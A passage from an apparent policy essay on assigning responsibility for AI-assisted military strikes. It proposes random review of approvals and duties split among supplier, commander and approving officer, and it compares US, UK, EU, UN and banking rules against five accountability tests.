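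Together, the experiments support asking people how they decided and telling them in advance that they will be asked. An army could choose one file in 20 at random and have the officer explain his decision to a reviewer outside his unit, before anyone knows how the strike turned out. An officer who handles 100 files a day would have to explain five. This would take time, but he would have a reason to read every file because he wouldn't know which ones would be chosen.

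### Naming someone without making a scapegoat

The main objection to naming one person is that everyone else can then feel less responsible. Suppose the defence ministry records the name of the officer who approves a strike, and the strike kills a baker. The officer loses his job, but the minister still accepts the same error rate, the commander orders strikes at the same pace, and the supplier keeps its contract. Christen and colleagues describe an experiment on rescue and military decisions in which participants rated an AI as a more trustworthy expert than a human but held it less morally responsible. This suggests that people may readily follow a machine and still look for a human to blame.

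The objection holds for rules that name only the last person in the chain. A rule can avoid it by naming several people and giving each a different question to answer. Such a rule passes Smith's test of fairness, which is whether people would choose it without knowing their own job. Knowing they might be a young lieutenant, they would accept blame only if the people who designed the weapon and trained her could also face it. They would also reject a rule under which the lieutenant answers for nothing, because they might be the general.

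In the strike chain, the duties might look like this:

| Person | What they answer for | What they need | What they could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named executive at the supplier | Honest test results and prompt warnings about faults | Error reports from the army | Damages and a ban from future contracts |
| The commander who deploys the system | The cut-off score, the time for each review and the decision to continue after errors | Error reports and the power to suspend the system | Loss of command |
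| The approving officer | Whether he properly checked this file | The evidence, training and enough time | Discipline for carelessness |

Anyone with the required state of mind could still face criminal charges. But an officer who has only 20 seconds could now blame the commander for giving him no more time, and the commander could blame the officer if he had 20 minutes and didn't open the phone records.

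Dividing duties could recreate the problem of many hands, since people can argue about where one duty ends and another begins. A default rule that makes the commander who deployed the system responsible for any duty nobody else has accepted would limit this problem. She would then have a strong reason to ask, before the first strike, who checks whether phone numbers have passed to new users.

The supplier's responsibility is the hardest to assign. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A government has good reasons not to let a company switch off its weapons in a war, but a supplier that can't stop the system shouldn't answer for the army's decision to keep using it. The supplier can still answer for failing to warn the army about a fault.

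Suppliers can also refuse to sell, though this may hurt their business. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

### The rules against the five tests

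No existing military rule passes all five tests for an individual strike. British banking rules come closest overall, but they identify the people who run a system, not those who approve each decision.

| Rule | A name | Knowledge and time | Power to refuse | A record | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Yes for approving a weapon, no for a strike | Training, but no minimum time | Yes for senior officials, unclear for operators | Auditable technology, but no clear duty to log each decision | None of its own |
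| UK JSP 936 | Yes for an organisation's AI, no for a strike | A general standard of oversight | Unclear for people who approve strikes | Mainly about projects, not strikes | None of its own |
| EU AI Act (not military) | Overseers chosen by the agency; two reviewers named in the log for remote identification | Training, but no minimum time | Yes | Automatic logs | Fines on organisations |
| GDPR Article 22 (not military) | No | Only if the human review is genuine | Yes, if the human review is genuine | Indirectly, through people's right to information | Fines on organisations |
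| UN principles of 2019 | Only a chain of command | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Left to states |
| War torts (proposal) | No | No | No | Only if claimants can see the files | The state pays |
| UK senior managers in banking | Yes, for each area of the business | Managers must take reasonable steps to inform themselves | Yes, within their area | Written statements and a map of duties | Fines and bans for individuals |
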